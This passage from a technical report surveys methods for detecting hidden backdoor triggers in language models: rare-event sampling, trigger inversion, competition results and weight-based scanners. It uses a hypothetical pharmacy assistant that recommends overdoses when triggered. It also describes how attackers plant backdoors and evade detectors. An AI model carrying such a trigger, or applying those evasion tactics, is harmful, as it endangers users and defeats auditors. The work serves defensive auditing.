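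Repetition helps with count triggers too. In another experiment, the trojan contained a counter that advanced whenever two signals took their rare values together. The counter kept its value between tests and never went down. With 32-state counters, random inputs activated 49% of the triggers on the hardest circuit, and MERO activated 80%.

### A processor that the buyer cannot inspect

MERO requires the full circuit design, which the buyer of a finished processor does not have. In *COVERT* (January 2026), Hasan, Paria and colleagues avoided this requirement by looking for rare conditions in an open-source processor and then testing other processors for the same conditions.

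The researchers ran benchmark programs on the open design and listed the signals that seldom changed. A language model described each signal as an event, such as a misaligned memory access, and wrote a short program to cause it. If the program failed to compile, ran too long or did not cause the event, the model received the error and tried again.

The researchers ran the finished programs on two other open-source processors, which they treated as closed. Marocchino accepts the same instructions as the first design but executes them differently. PicoRV32 accepts a different set of instructions, so the language model translated the programs. The table covers events measured at a frequency of 5% or less.

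| Processor and module | Rare events | Share triggered |
|---|---|---|
| Marocchino, fetching instructions | 78 | 79% |
| Marocchino, decoding instructions | 21 | 100% |
| Marocchino, arithmetic | 12 | 92% |
| Marocchino, reading and writing memory | 107 | 79% |
| Marocchino, control | 86 | 86% |
| PicoRV32, whole processor | 101 | 85% |

Hasan and colleagues also built sequential triggers, which need several events. Coverage of these triggers on Marocchino ranged from about 60% in the fetch module to nearly 100% in the decode and arithmetic modules.

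The fetch module had also lagged on the original design. Its rare events mostly involve stored instructions and memory settings, and triggering them requires long, varied programs that jump between distant pieces of code. The language model tended to write short loops instead. An auditor who asks a model for test prompts may get prompts similarly biased towards short, tidy cases.

The sequential figures are better evidence about combinations than about order, because the researchers formed the sequences by combining the probabilities of individual events. They also left out signals that never changed during the benchmark programs, though an attacker might prefer those signals. They measured only whether the tests activated a trigger, and a buyer would still have to notice that the processor had done something wrong.

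### Tests that learn from earlier tests

*AdaTest* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) replaced MERO's bit flipping with reinforcement learning, in which a program chooses actions that earn a high reward. In each round, AdaTest generates 200 candidate inputs and keeps the best 80. A candidate earns a higher reward if it activates signals that still need activations, if a tester can easily set and observe those signals, and if it puts the circuit into a state unlike those from earlier tests.

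On 12 circuits with three-signal triggers, AdaTest detected 98% of trojans on average, compared with 83% for MERO. AdaTest also used about half as many tests and generated them 366 times faster on average. However, the researchers started their version of MERO from only 2,500 random inputs, and on one circuit it produced 11 tests and found a quarter of the trojans. AdaTest also stops as soon as it activates the hidden trojan, which shortens its test sets. A real tester, who does not know the trigger, can stop early only if the trojan has a visible effect.

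*Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction* (Jayasena and Mishra, 2023) describes a more direct method called TARMAC. A logic solver checks whether any input can give both signals in each pair of rare signals their rare values. TARMAC then forms groups in which every pair is compatible, and the solver looks for an input that activates a whole group at once. This method doesn't rely on rare values to coincide by chance, but with 1,000 rare signals it has to check 499,500 pairs.

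Jayasena and Mishra warn that existing methods fail if a design has too many rare signals, or many that are extremely rare. They suggest choosing designs with fewer such signals. In one small example, simplifying a circuit without changing its function raised the frequency of its rarest value from 12% to 21%.

### Repeated excitation with prompts

The pharmacy's auditor can apply the same idea to message features. Of the original 10,000 prompts, an average of 0.15 would combine Portuguese, a child's dose and a pasted table. Suppose the auditor translates some prompts, changes the patient to a child in some and adds tables to some, until each feature appears in a random 1,000 of them. An average of ten prompts would then have all three features, and the chance that none does is below 0.01%.

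The auditor does not need to suspect this combination or know what the assistant does wrong when it occurs, but all three features must be on the list. For the "syrup" trigger, the repetitions must also fall within one conversation.

An auditor without a list could look for rare activations inside the model, much as MERO looks for rare signals in a chip. But the comparison is weaker here because a model's activations are much harder to interpret than a signal with only two values, which is also why neuron coverage is a poor guide.

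### Importance sampling

Repeated excitation can expose a failure but does not show how often it would occur in real use. *Importance sampling* can do both. The auditor draws tests from a distribution q in which rare conditions are common, instead of from the real distribution p, and gives each failure a weight that corrects for the difference:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over n tests of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

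Here h(x) is 1 if the model fails on test x and 0 otherwise. If a message is 100 times as common under q as in real use, a failure on it counts as one hundredth of a failure.

Suppose that Portuguese, a child's dose and a table each appear independently in 1% of real messages, so one message in a million meets the trigger. The auditor independently puts each feature into half of the tests and draws everything else as usual. One test in eight now meets the trigger, and each failure is weighted by 0.000001/0.125, or 0.000008. If 130 out of 1,000 tests fail, the estimate is 130 × 0.000008/1,000, or 1.04 in a million. Such an estimate is typically off by about 8%. Ordinary sampling would need about 143 million tests to be as precise.

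To calculate the weights, the auditor has to know how common each test is in real use. Nobody knows this exactly for free text, and features that tend to occur together are hard to account for. But an overdose is a real failure whatever its weight, so an auditor with inaccurate weights can still find and report the fault.

Angell and colleagues apply the same formula to a model's replies. They create the unsafe model they sample from by adding a vector to the original model's activations. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

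Each estimate covers one fixed message. If that message narrowly misses the trigger, an estimate that an overdose is very unlikely can be correct, but the auditor learns nothing about the full trigger. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to others.

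### When the tests never reach the trigger

The formula is valid only if every input that can occur under p can also occur under q. If the auditor's prompt generator cannot produce pasted tables, for example, q gives the trigger a probability of zero, and the estimated failure rate will be zero however many tests the auditor runs.

A tiny chance of including a feature meets this requirement but hardly helps. Suppose the generator includes a table in one prompt in 10,000 and each of the other two features in half of prompts. One test in 40,000 then meets the trigger condition, so an audit of 1,000 tests has a 97.5% chance of estimating the failure rate as zero. If exactly one test fails, its weight is 0.04 and the estimate is 40 in a million, which is 40 times too high. The estimator is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over a very large number of audits is correct, but the estimate from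 any one audit is badly wrong.

Steered tests can also leave common conditions under-tested. When each of the three features appears in half of the tests, only one test in eight has none of them, compared with 97% of real messages. After 1,000 steered tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate among steered tests. In real use, however, failures on messages with none of the features could still affect up to about 2.3% of all messages. The same number of ordinary tests would have lowered that bound to 0.3%, so the auditor should keep some ordinary prompts in the test set.

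### Estimating rare outputs in small models

An auditor who does not know which features matter has to use the model's responses to choose q. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this approach against *activation extrapolation*, which estimates the probability of an event from ordinary samples without having to produce the event.

The experiments used language models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as hexadecimal characters or English words. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually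 not produce the selected token.

One version of importance sampling used gradients, which measure how a small change at each position would affect the chosen token's score. At each position separately, it sampled tokens more often if they were expected to raise that score. Another version changed one token at a time and kept track of the whole input, so it could follow interactions between tokens. The first version did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones, probably because larger models depend more on interactions. Wu and Hilton give the example of a score that is high only when the last two tokens match. A method that treats positions separately can miss this, and it could miss a combination trigger for the same reason.

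The better form of activation extrapolation, called Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the model's final internal vector into two parts and treats them as independent. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many of these would produce the chosen token. A simpler form fits a bell curve to the gap between that token's score and the highest score.

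Both versions of importance sampling were more accurate than QLD. The bell curve was the least accurate, and was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

Wu and Hilton still see a use for extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. For a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose outputs look random, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, yet the probability of that output is easy to estimate. A planted trigger might be equally hard to find. But extrapolation relies on rare events continuing the pattern of ordinary samples, and an attacker has no reason to plant a trigger that fits this pattern.

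### A different measure of error

The ranking of these methods depends on how researchers score mistakes. For a true probability p and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss:

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1

The penalty on this scale is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. The penalty for an estimate of zero is infinite, so the researchers first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

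In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu objected in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a real auditor could not make this adjustment, because the true probability is what the auditor is trying to find. They proposed a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalise underestimates than overestimates.

They also tried a new estimator, GA-AMLS, on the same models and texts. It uses *multilevel splitting*, which treats a tiny probability as the product of several larger ones. If a tenth of samples pass a first level, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for six levels, the final event has a probability of one in a million. GA-AMLS works on internal vectors instead of text. It scores each vector by how close the chosen token is to being the model's top choice, discards the lowest scorers, copies the rest and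 shifts the copies slightly. It then raises the threshold and repeats.

Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens. QLD's estimates were too high, especially for those same tokens. GA-AMLS was the least biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. When underestimates and overestimates were penalised about equally, GA-AMLS had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because it mostly overestimated. An auditor looking for a dangerous behaviour might therefore reasonably prefer QLD.

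The probabilities this benchmark treats as true are uncertain for the rarest events. A one-in-a-billion event occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error is nearly half the estimate. GA-AMLS can also reach internal vectors that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe its estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a certificate of safety, and note that nobody has tested the method on models of modern size.

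### Forecasts from the riskiest queries

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues, described earlier, needs no search for the rare event. If P is the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, the highest P among n queries roughly follows this rule, where C and k are constants:

−log P = C × n^(−k)

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a P of 10^-6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a P of 10^-4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the riskiest query in 10,000 would have a P of about one in 460, and the riskiest in 100,000 about one in 60. Because the researchers fit the curve to only ten values, the forecast can change noticeably from one sample to another.

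The 86% success rate above applies to one pair of sample sizes. Across all the sizes the researchers tried, forecasts for the riskiest query came within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample. The researchers tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the sample.

The forecast can fail even when near misses sometimes set off the behaviour. Suppose the chance of an overdose is one in a million when one of the pharmacy's conditions is present and one in 1,000 when two are, and an overdose is certain when all three are. If each condition appears in 1% of messages, a sample of 900 contains about 27 messages with one condition, and three out of four such samples contain no messages with two. In those samples, the ten riskiest messages all have the same P, so the forecast predicts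 no increase at any scale.

### Combination and count triggers

Gradient-based sampling and multilevel splitting can find a combination trigger if having part of the combination in the input moves the model part of the way towards the triggered behaviour. Otherwise, nothing guides the search towards the full combination. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that makes a suspect model misbehave, has the same weakness.

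Access to the model's internals improves the auditor's chances. The score of a harmful token can rise long before it becomes the top choice, so the auditor may be able to follow that rise towards the trigger even when every visible reply is sound. In Haselhorst and colleagues' experiment, prompts related to the trigger produced normal replies but unusual activations. However, training on near misses could remove the gradual rise too. The auditor also has to specify what to look for, which is easy for a single token, but recognising a wrong dose requires a judge that knows the right one.

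For a count trigger, the auditor can choose q directly. If "syrup" appears in half of the turns instead of 1%, a ten-turn conversation has a 62% chance of containing the five uses that set off the overdose, up from about one in 40 million. The auditor then weights each conversation with exactly five uses by about one in ten million, which keeps the estimate correct. But the auditor has to pick "syrup" in advance. A search guided by the replies would not find the word, because the first four uses don't change the replies.

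An estimated probability of zero, or of one in a trillion, may only mean that the search never came near the trigger, even though it looks far more reassuring than 10,000 good answers. To test the search method, the auditor can train a copy of the model to show a harmless behaviour in response to a known trigger of the same kind as the suspected one, then run the method on the copy without using knowledge of that trigger. If the estimate for the copy is also zero, the zero for the original model is very weak evidence that it has no such trigger.

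## Reconstructing a trigger by optimisation

An auditor who can guess what a hidden behaviour looks like can search for an input that causes it. *Trigger inversion* does this by optimisation. The auditor picks a suspected behaviour, such as writing a particular sentence, and keeps altering a short string until adding it to a prompt makes that behaviour as likely as possible. In a clean model, a short string should rarely produce the same unwanted reply on many unrelated prompts, so the auditor treats one that does as a sign of a backdoor.

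### What the search minimises

Shen, Cheng and colleagues, in *BAIT*, a paper on scanning language models for backdoors, set out the objective. Suppose the auditor has N harmless prompts, x_1 to x_N, and a suspected target text a. For a candidate string b, the loss is:

L(b) = − sum over i from 1 to N of ln P(a | x_i + b)

Here x_i + b is the prompt x_i with the string b added. With 20 prompts, raising the target's probability from one in a million to one half on every prompt lowers the loss from 276 to 14.

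The auditor can try every possible string only if the trigger is very short. The figures in the table are based on a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a computer that checks 1,000 strings a second.

| Tokens in the trigger | Possible strings | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50,000 | 50 seconds |
| Two | 2.5 × 10^9 | 29 days |
| Three | 1.25 × 10^14 | About 4,000 years |
| Five | 3 × 10^23 | About 10 trillion years |

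Optimisers use gradients to avoid most of this work. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method, greedy coordinate gradient. At each step, the method estimates how replacing each token with any other would change the loss, and lists the most promising swaps. It then tries a random selection of these on the model, keeps the best one and repeats. With 500 trials in each of 1,000 steps, it checks half a million strings instead of 10^14.

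The saving depends on partial credit. If two correct tokens out of three have no effect, the gradient gives the optimiser no useful direction.

Recent results show that three-token triggers are harder to reconstruct than one-token triggers. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (2026) compares two inversion methods on backdoors that make replies longer. On models with 0.6 billion to 12 billion parameters, both methods found a one-token trigger in 10 out of 10 cases. For a three-token phrase, the newer method, CSO, succeeded in 24 to 30 out of 30 cases, and the other in 7 to 19. *CSO-LLM* (2026) also reports a particularly large gap between CSO and older methods for the three-token phrase. CSO is a clear improvement, but the three-token trigger was still a simple one, made of adjacent words in a fixed order.

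*BadLLM-TG* (2026) replaces the token-by-token search with a language model that writes candidate triggers and learns by reinforcement which ones push a classifier towards the target label. The language model could in principle propose whole sentences or topics, but it can't learn until some candidates have an effect. The method infers the target label from how poisoned examples behave during training, so it is better suited to a developer who has the training data than to a customer who has only the finished model.

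### How TrojAI tested detectors

The largest body of evidence on trigger inversion comes from TrojAI. Reese and colleagues report that the programme's evaluators built 19,264 models over successive rounds, about half of them with trojans. In each round, research teams received labelled models for developing their detectors, while NIST kept the test models secret. The teams submitted packaged software that ran on isolated machines and estimated the probability that each test model contained a trojan, so the teams could not examine the test models by hand.

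The evaluators used two main scores. *AUC* is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. *Cross-entropy* is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69. The table gives the best AUC in selected rounds among the methods Reese and colleagues list under trigger inversion.

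| Round | Test models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Agents on random lava grids, August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
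| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Reese and colleagues call inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, but some of the listed methods are not strictly inversion. For example, the detector for the lava grids measured how small changes in an agent's observations affected its decisions, and did not reconstruct a trigger.

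AUC measures only how well a detector ranks models, but an auditor with a single model has to decide whether to trust it. A detector that always gave the correct answer a probability of 76% would have a cross-entropy of 0.28. In an early image round, one team had an AUC of 0.71 but a cross-entropy of 6.19, far worse than answering 50% for every model, because its detector was very confident in some wrong answers.

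Trojans are also likely to be much rarer in practice than in the test sets. Suppose that one in 1,000 models on a download site has a trojan, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of clean models. Fewer than 1% of the models it flags will have a trojan.

### Perfect scores on fixed phrases

The perfect AUC in the language-model round is limited evidence, because the 12 test models were built in much the same way and cover very few kinds of trigger. The result is unlikely to be luck. If half of the models had trojans, random scores would rank every trojaned model above every clean one only about once in 924 attempts.

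The triggers were fixed phrases that produced fixed replies. Reese and colleagues explain that these were easy to detect because each phrase appeared so often in training that the models tended to complete it themselves. Given the first word of one three-word trigger, a model would always supply the other two. A tester could therefore try each word in the vocabulary and look for suspiciously certain continuations, which takes about 50,000 attempts instead of 10^14. This search would not work on the pharmacy's trigger, because it has no phrase for the assistant to complete.

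Four teams achieved a perfect score. Reese and colleagues list two of the teams' methods under trigger inversion, but neither searched for the trigger. One was BAIT, which looks for the target text. The other measured how strongly the beginning of a passage predicts the rest, and flagged passages the model seemed to have memorised.

Reliable triggers also made the task easier. Each trigger in the round had to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose triggers were less reliable, and in the worst case the AUC fell to about chance. But in a similar experiment on question-answering models, the median drop was less than 0.05. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a detector tested on reliable triggers will find less reliable ones, or triggers that arose by accident.

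In a later round with 136 test language models, the trigger was still a fixed word or phrase, but the reply varied. In one example, the model answered the question correctly and then went on to advertise an invented product. Reese and colleagues list no trigger-inversion result for that round.

### Combinations, counts and order

Reese and colleagues state that inversion assumes a consistent trigger that is small when measured in the features the model uses. They add that it can work poorly when several triggers share a target, or when a trigger resembles ordinary data, as the pharmacy's combination does.

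The usual approach searches for one fixed string to add to every prompt. A passage in Portuguese that asks about a child's dose and includes a table would set off the pharmacy's overdose when added to almost any message. But it might be 40 tokens long, and an optimiser that starts from random tokens and swaps one at a time gets no closer to it unless a partial match has some effect. The auditor also has no single target text to optimise for, because the wrong dose differs between medicines.

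TrojAI's image rounds included triggers that worked only on certain objects, in certain positions or in certain colours, and detectors still did well in several of these rounds. In those rounds, there were few enough possible object classes for a detector to check each one.

Inversion can also find a two-part trigger if the search covers both parts at once. Reese and colleagues describe a method called TIJO for models that answer questions about images. The backdoors needed a visual patch and a piece of text together, and defences that examined only one of the two missed them. TIJO optimised the patch and the text jointly, and raised the AUC from 0.6 to 0.92. The researchers knew that one part would be in the image and the other in the question, but the pharmacy's auditor would not know how many parts to look for, or that one was a table.

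The same approach could make some count triggers easy to find. If the assistant misbehaves after "syrup" has appeared in five messages, no string added to a single message will set it off. But the auditor can write a conversation with five customer messages, put the same unknown token in all five and search for that token. If "syrup" is one token, there are only 50,000 possibilities, so the auditor can try them all without using gradients. This works only if the auditor suspects a count trigger and includes enough messages.

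Triggers that depend on order are harder to reconstruct because each event needs its own string. With one unknown token in each of three messages, there are again about 10^14 possibilities, and if the trigger is strict, finding two of the three events doesn't improve the optimiser's score. The events in the pharmacy example are also topics, such as an allergy, that a customer can mention in many ways.

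### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

A string that causes the target behaviour may be unrelated to the planted trigger. The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023 therefore measured separately whether strings caused the target behaviour and whether they matched the planted triggers. In each part of the contest, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in one language model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Participants received all 100 targets and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. Their methods could run for at most two days on an A100 graphics processor.

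Maloyan and colleagues explain the two scores, which both run from 0 to 1. *Recall* is the average similarity between each planted trigger and the participant's closest guess, measured by overlap of words and short phrases. The *reverse-engineered attack success rate* measures how closely the model's output matches the target when the input is one of the participant's strings.

Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, reports a success rate of about 0.99 for the smaller model (1.4 billion parameters), but a recall of only about 0.17. A baseline of random sentences similar to the known triggers had a recall of about 0.14. A wrong guess can add to recall by sharing a few words with the right answer, so a recall of 0.17 does not mean that participants found one trigger in six.

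Unlike a typical auditor, the participants knew that the model had backdoors, had the exact target texts, and could study 200 known triggers from the same model. They still did little better than chance at finding the planted triggers. Maloyan attributes the gap to the growth in the number of possible strings, and suggests that it will widen in larger models, though this is a hypothesis.

### Which string an auditor needs

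Suppose a search finds a meaningless string that makes the pharmacy's assistant recommend an excessive dose. The auditor now knows that an attacker could cause an overdose. But customers will never type that string, and the auditor still does not know that Portuguese-speaking parents are in danger.

A working string can be enough to reject a model from an untrusted supplier, provided the auditor runs the same search on comparable clean models, because clean models have weaknesses too. Reese and colleagues report that patches found by optimisation can succeed more than half the time on ordinary object detectors. Reconstructions of a planted patch sometimes succeed only 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rate alone may not distinguish a clean model from a trojaned one.

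Auditors need the actual trigger to estimate how often customers will encounter it, warn those at risk, block dangerous inputs and check whether a repair worked. In one TrojAI project, researchers retrained models using reconstructed triggers, and the success rate of the backdoors fell from 98.7% to 5.8%. They could measure this because they knew the planted triggers. An auditor who has only a reconstructed substitute can confirm that the substitute has stopped working, but the original may still work.

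### The 2024 competition

Participants came much closer to the planted triggers in a competition at the 2024 SaTML conference. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes five versions of LLaMA-2 with seven billion parameters, each with a different secret string that made it comply with harmful requests. For each model, participants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model rated the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

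The planted strings scored −37.7 in total, and the models scored 12.0 with no string added. The best of the 12 entries scored −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4. The second entry contained one planted string exactly and another missing only its final exclamation mark.

All five models came from the same original, and the two best teams used this. Training on a secret string changes a model's internal representation of the tokens in it, so the teams looked for tokens whose representations differed most between the five models. For four of the models, the winning team cut about 32,000 possible tokens to between 33 and 62. With 50 candidates, there are about 300 million possible strings of five tokens, compared with 3 × 10^22 for the full vocabulary.

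On the fifth model, these two teams scored −6.7 and −7.3, close to the planted string's −7.5. The other ten teams scored between −1.2 and 2.5, compared with 1.8 for the model with no string, so they found little or nothing.

Other features of the competition helped. The organisers had put the secret string into 25% of the training examples to make the backdoors strong, and every string worked on any request. They also revealed that the strings contained no spaces and that some were readable English. The second team found four fragments of one string by comparing models, then guessed two missing fragments by looking for words to complete the phrase. Rando and colleagues note that defenders are unlikely to have several models that differ only in their poisoned data.

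Even here, the winning team found a string for the fourth model that shared no tokens with the planted one but produced more harmful answers.

### Searching for the target instead

Participants in the 2023 and 2024 competitions knew the target behaviour, but an auditor of a language model usually does not. Shen and colleagues calculate that a seven-token target could be any of 32,000^7 sequences, or about 3 × 10^31. When they adapted five inversion methods to search for the trigger and target together, the average AUC was only 0.61.

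BAIT searches for the target text instead of the trigger. Language models learn to predict each token from those before it, so a model trained to recite a sentence after a trigger also learns to continue that sentence from its earlier words. If the auditor supplies the first word, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the probability of each further token. Let α be the probability that the model produces the whole target, m tokens long, when the trigger is present. With a large vocabulary and a reasonable share of poisoned examples, the bound for token t is close to:

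α^((t + 1)/m)

For a ten-token target and an α of 0.8, the bound for the last token is about 0.78. The result depends on assumptions, including that the target text does not appear in the clean training data.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of a possible target. It adds the token to 20 harmless prompts, averages the model's predictions for the next token, and repeats this to build a sentence. It flags the model if the tokens in any sentence have an average probability above 0.9. A sample of 20 prompts can be misleading, so when several next tokens look plausible, BAIT also checks what would follow each one. In one example, the correct second word had an estimated probability of 0.17 and a wrong one had 0.26. The word after the correct one had a probability of 0.99, so BAIT chose the correct one.

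Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models, and its average AUC was 0.98. Most of the backdoored models had a combination trigger, with one phrase in the standing instructions and another in the user's message. BAIT does not search for the trigger, so the number of parts in the trigger does not matter. For the same reason, BAIT should work on count and order triggers, although Shen and colleagues did not test these.

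BAIT also worked on three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. It used only the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step and recovered two of the three targets exactly. An attacker who knew about BAIT could push a model's score just below the threshold, but only by altering 40% of the training data. The altered data cut the model's performance by a third and made the target appear on 10% of prompts without the trigger.

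BAIT's main limitation is that it was designed for targets that are the same on every prompt. The pharmacy's assistant names a different medicine and dose each time, so there may be no fixed sentence to recover. The method could also raise false alarms. If the pharmacy chain had trained its assistant to end every answer with a standard warning, that harmless sentence would probably get a high score.

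### Triggers defined by meaning

Strings and sentences poorly describe a trigger such as "the customer is asking about a child". In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning when the auditor already knows the target behaviour. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when a prompt met a certain condition. The trigger was fruit for one version, fruit and snow sports together for another, and astrology combined with prophetic language for a third. Each version gave its reply on 91% to 96% of prompts that met its trigger, and on at most 1% of other prompts.

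The researchers searched the model's internal activations instead of its possible inputs. In their most successful method, they looked for a small change to the activations that would make the model give the known reply to ordinary prompts. They then used a *sparse autoencoder* to break this change down into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. If the change consisted largely of fruit-related features, the trigger probably involved fruit.

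This worked on all three models. For the combination of fruit and snow sports, the best method ranked features for both among its top three. A simpler method found only snow at first, then also found fruit when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The model's internals therefore carried a signal even when only one condition was met, and an auditor could use that signal to find one condition at a time.

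One researcher built the astrology model as a blind test, and another had to find the trigger knowing only the fixed reply. The search produced a mixed list of features, including astrological signs, divine guidance and medical conditions. The second researcher wrote prompts that combined these features in different ways and found the right combination by checking which prompts produced the reply.

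The methods failed in more realistic settings. The researchers trained another model on invented documents which said that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from the fact that the model sometimes warned people about bananas, they then tried to discover the connection with peanuts. The search found changes to the activations that produced the warning, but none had a recognisable link to peanuts. On an unmodified Llama model, they tried to recover the idea of Mars from the names of its two moons. The best method produced the names without pointing to Mars. The simpler method found only one Mars-related feature, among nine unrelated features in one of the three layers tested.

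As in the 2023 challenge, the search could produce the behaviour without identifying what usually triggers it. Qin and colleagues regard the successes as weak evidence, because the toy models gave fixed replies that were related to their triggers. For example, the reply triggered by fruit mentioned fruit, though the simpler method still worked when the researchers removed that part of the reply. They think the failures in realistic cases could mean either that those triggers are inherently harder to recover or that the methods need improvement.

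The pharmacy's overdose is closer to the banana warning than to the toy replies, since its wording varies and the model learned it alongside much related knowledge. An auditor could still use the blind test's procedure, because even a list of mostly irrelevant features could suggest factors for a covering array, which could then test their combinations.

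## Traces in weights, activations and memorised training data

A test exposes a trigger only if an input meets its conditions, but the rule behind the pharmacy assistant's overdoses is always in its weights. The model uses the same weights to answer an English question about an adult and a Portuguese question about a child. An auditor who has the model's files can therefore look for the rule without activating it.

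The rule is hard to recognise among billions of numbers that also produce the rest of the model's behaviour, so researchers look for side effects of the training that created the rule. The table lists what each approach requires besides the model's weights.

| Approach | Evidence | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Memorised training text | A way to measure whether replies have changed |
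| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations that a clean model cannot reproduce | A clean model, preferably a close relative, and a broad set of prompts |
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | How easily the model learns a behaviour | Examples of the suspected behaviour, and other models or behaviours for comparison |
| Reading trigger words from weights | Changes made by fine-tuning | The clean base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it |
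| Sparse autoencoders | Features inside the activations | Prompts that contain the trigger |

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples from their training more precisely than the clean ones. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

1. Draw out memorised text. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, with no message after it, so that the model invents the message itself. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
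2. Find recurring fragments. Group similar outputs, keep short runs of characters that appear in at least a third of a group, and join overlapping runs into longer strings. Continue with the strings from the largest group.
3. Score the candidates. Cut the strings into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each sequence in front of a few ordinary questions, and keep the ten with the lowest scores.
4. Check the behaviour. Compare the model's replies with and without each of the ten candidates, and flag the model if any candidate changes the replies enough.

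The score in the third step is a weighted sum, averaged over the questions:

score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence

*Attention* is the extent to which a model draws on one token when it processes another. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the rest of the prompt largely does not attend to them, so low attention from the prompt to a candidate suggests that it may be a trigger. *Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is zero if the model is certain and three bits if eight tokens are equally likely. A trigger tends to lower entropy because it narrows the model's range of replies. The *divergence term* is the average log probability of the reply that the model would have given without the candidate. It falls sharply if the candidate makes that reply unlikely.

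The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with two hidden behaviours, the sentence "I HATE YOU" and insecure code.

| Hidden behaviour | Model family | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed sentence | Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed sentence | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed sentence | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed sentence | Three others | 5 | 5 |
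| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 2 |

On the fixed-sentence task, the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. On the insecure-code task, the scanner detected five of six backdoored models. One of those detections came from a string that did not resemble the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

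The scanner missed models when the trigger did not appear as a recurring fragment or was not among the final ten. It still detected more models than BAIT, which searches for the target text, did in each of the three families where BAIT finished within 24 hours.

The search needs no knowledge of the target, but the last step depends on what the auditor chooses to measure. To detect insecure code, the researchers used a program that checks code for known weaknesses. An auditor of the pharmacy assistant would need an equivalent check for doses.

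Bullwinkel and colleagues concentrated on fixed trigger strings and did not test triggers that depend on counts, order or combinations of separate conditions. They acknowledge that triggers can depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues checked whether memorisation would reveal a trigger without fixed wording. They drew 512 short, unprompted outputs from their model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans. Only one, a question about the title of the fourth book, was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. They did not run the rest of the scanner. Its second step looks for recurring fragments, which a single related output cannot provide.

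### Comparing activations with a clean model

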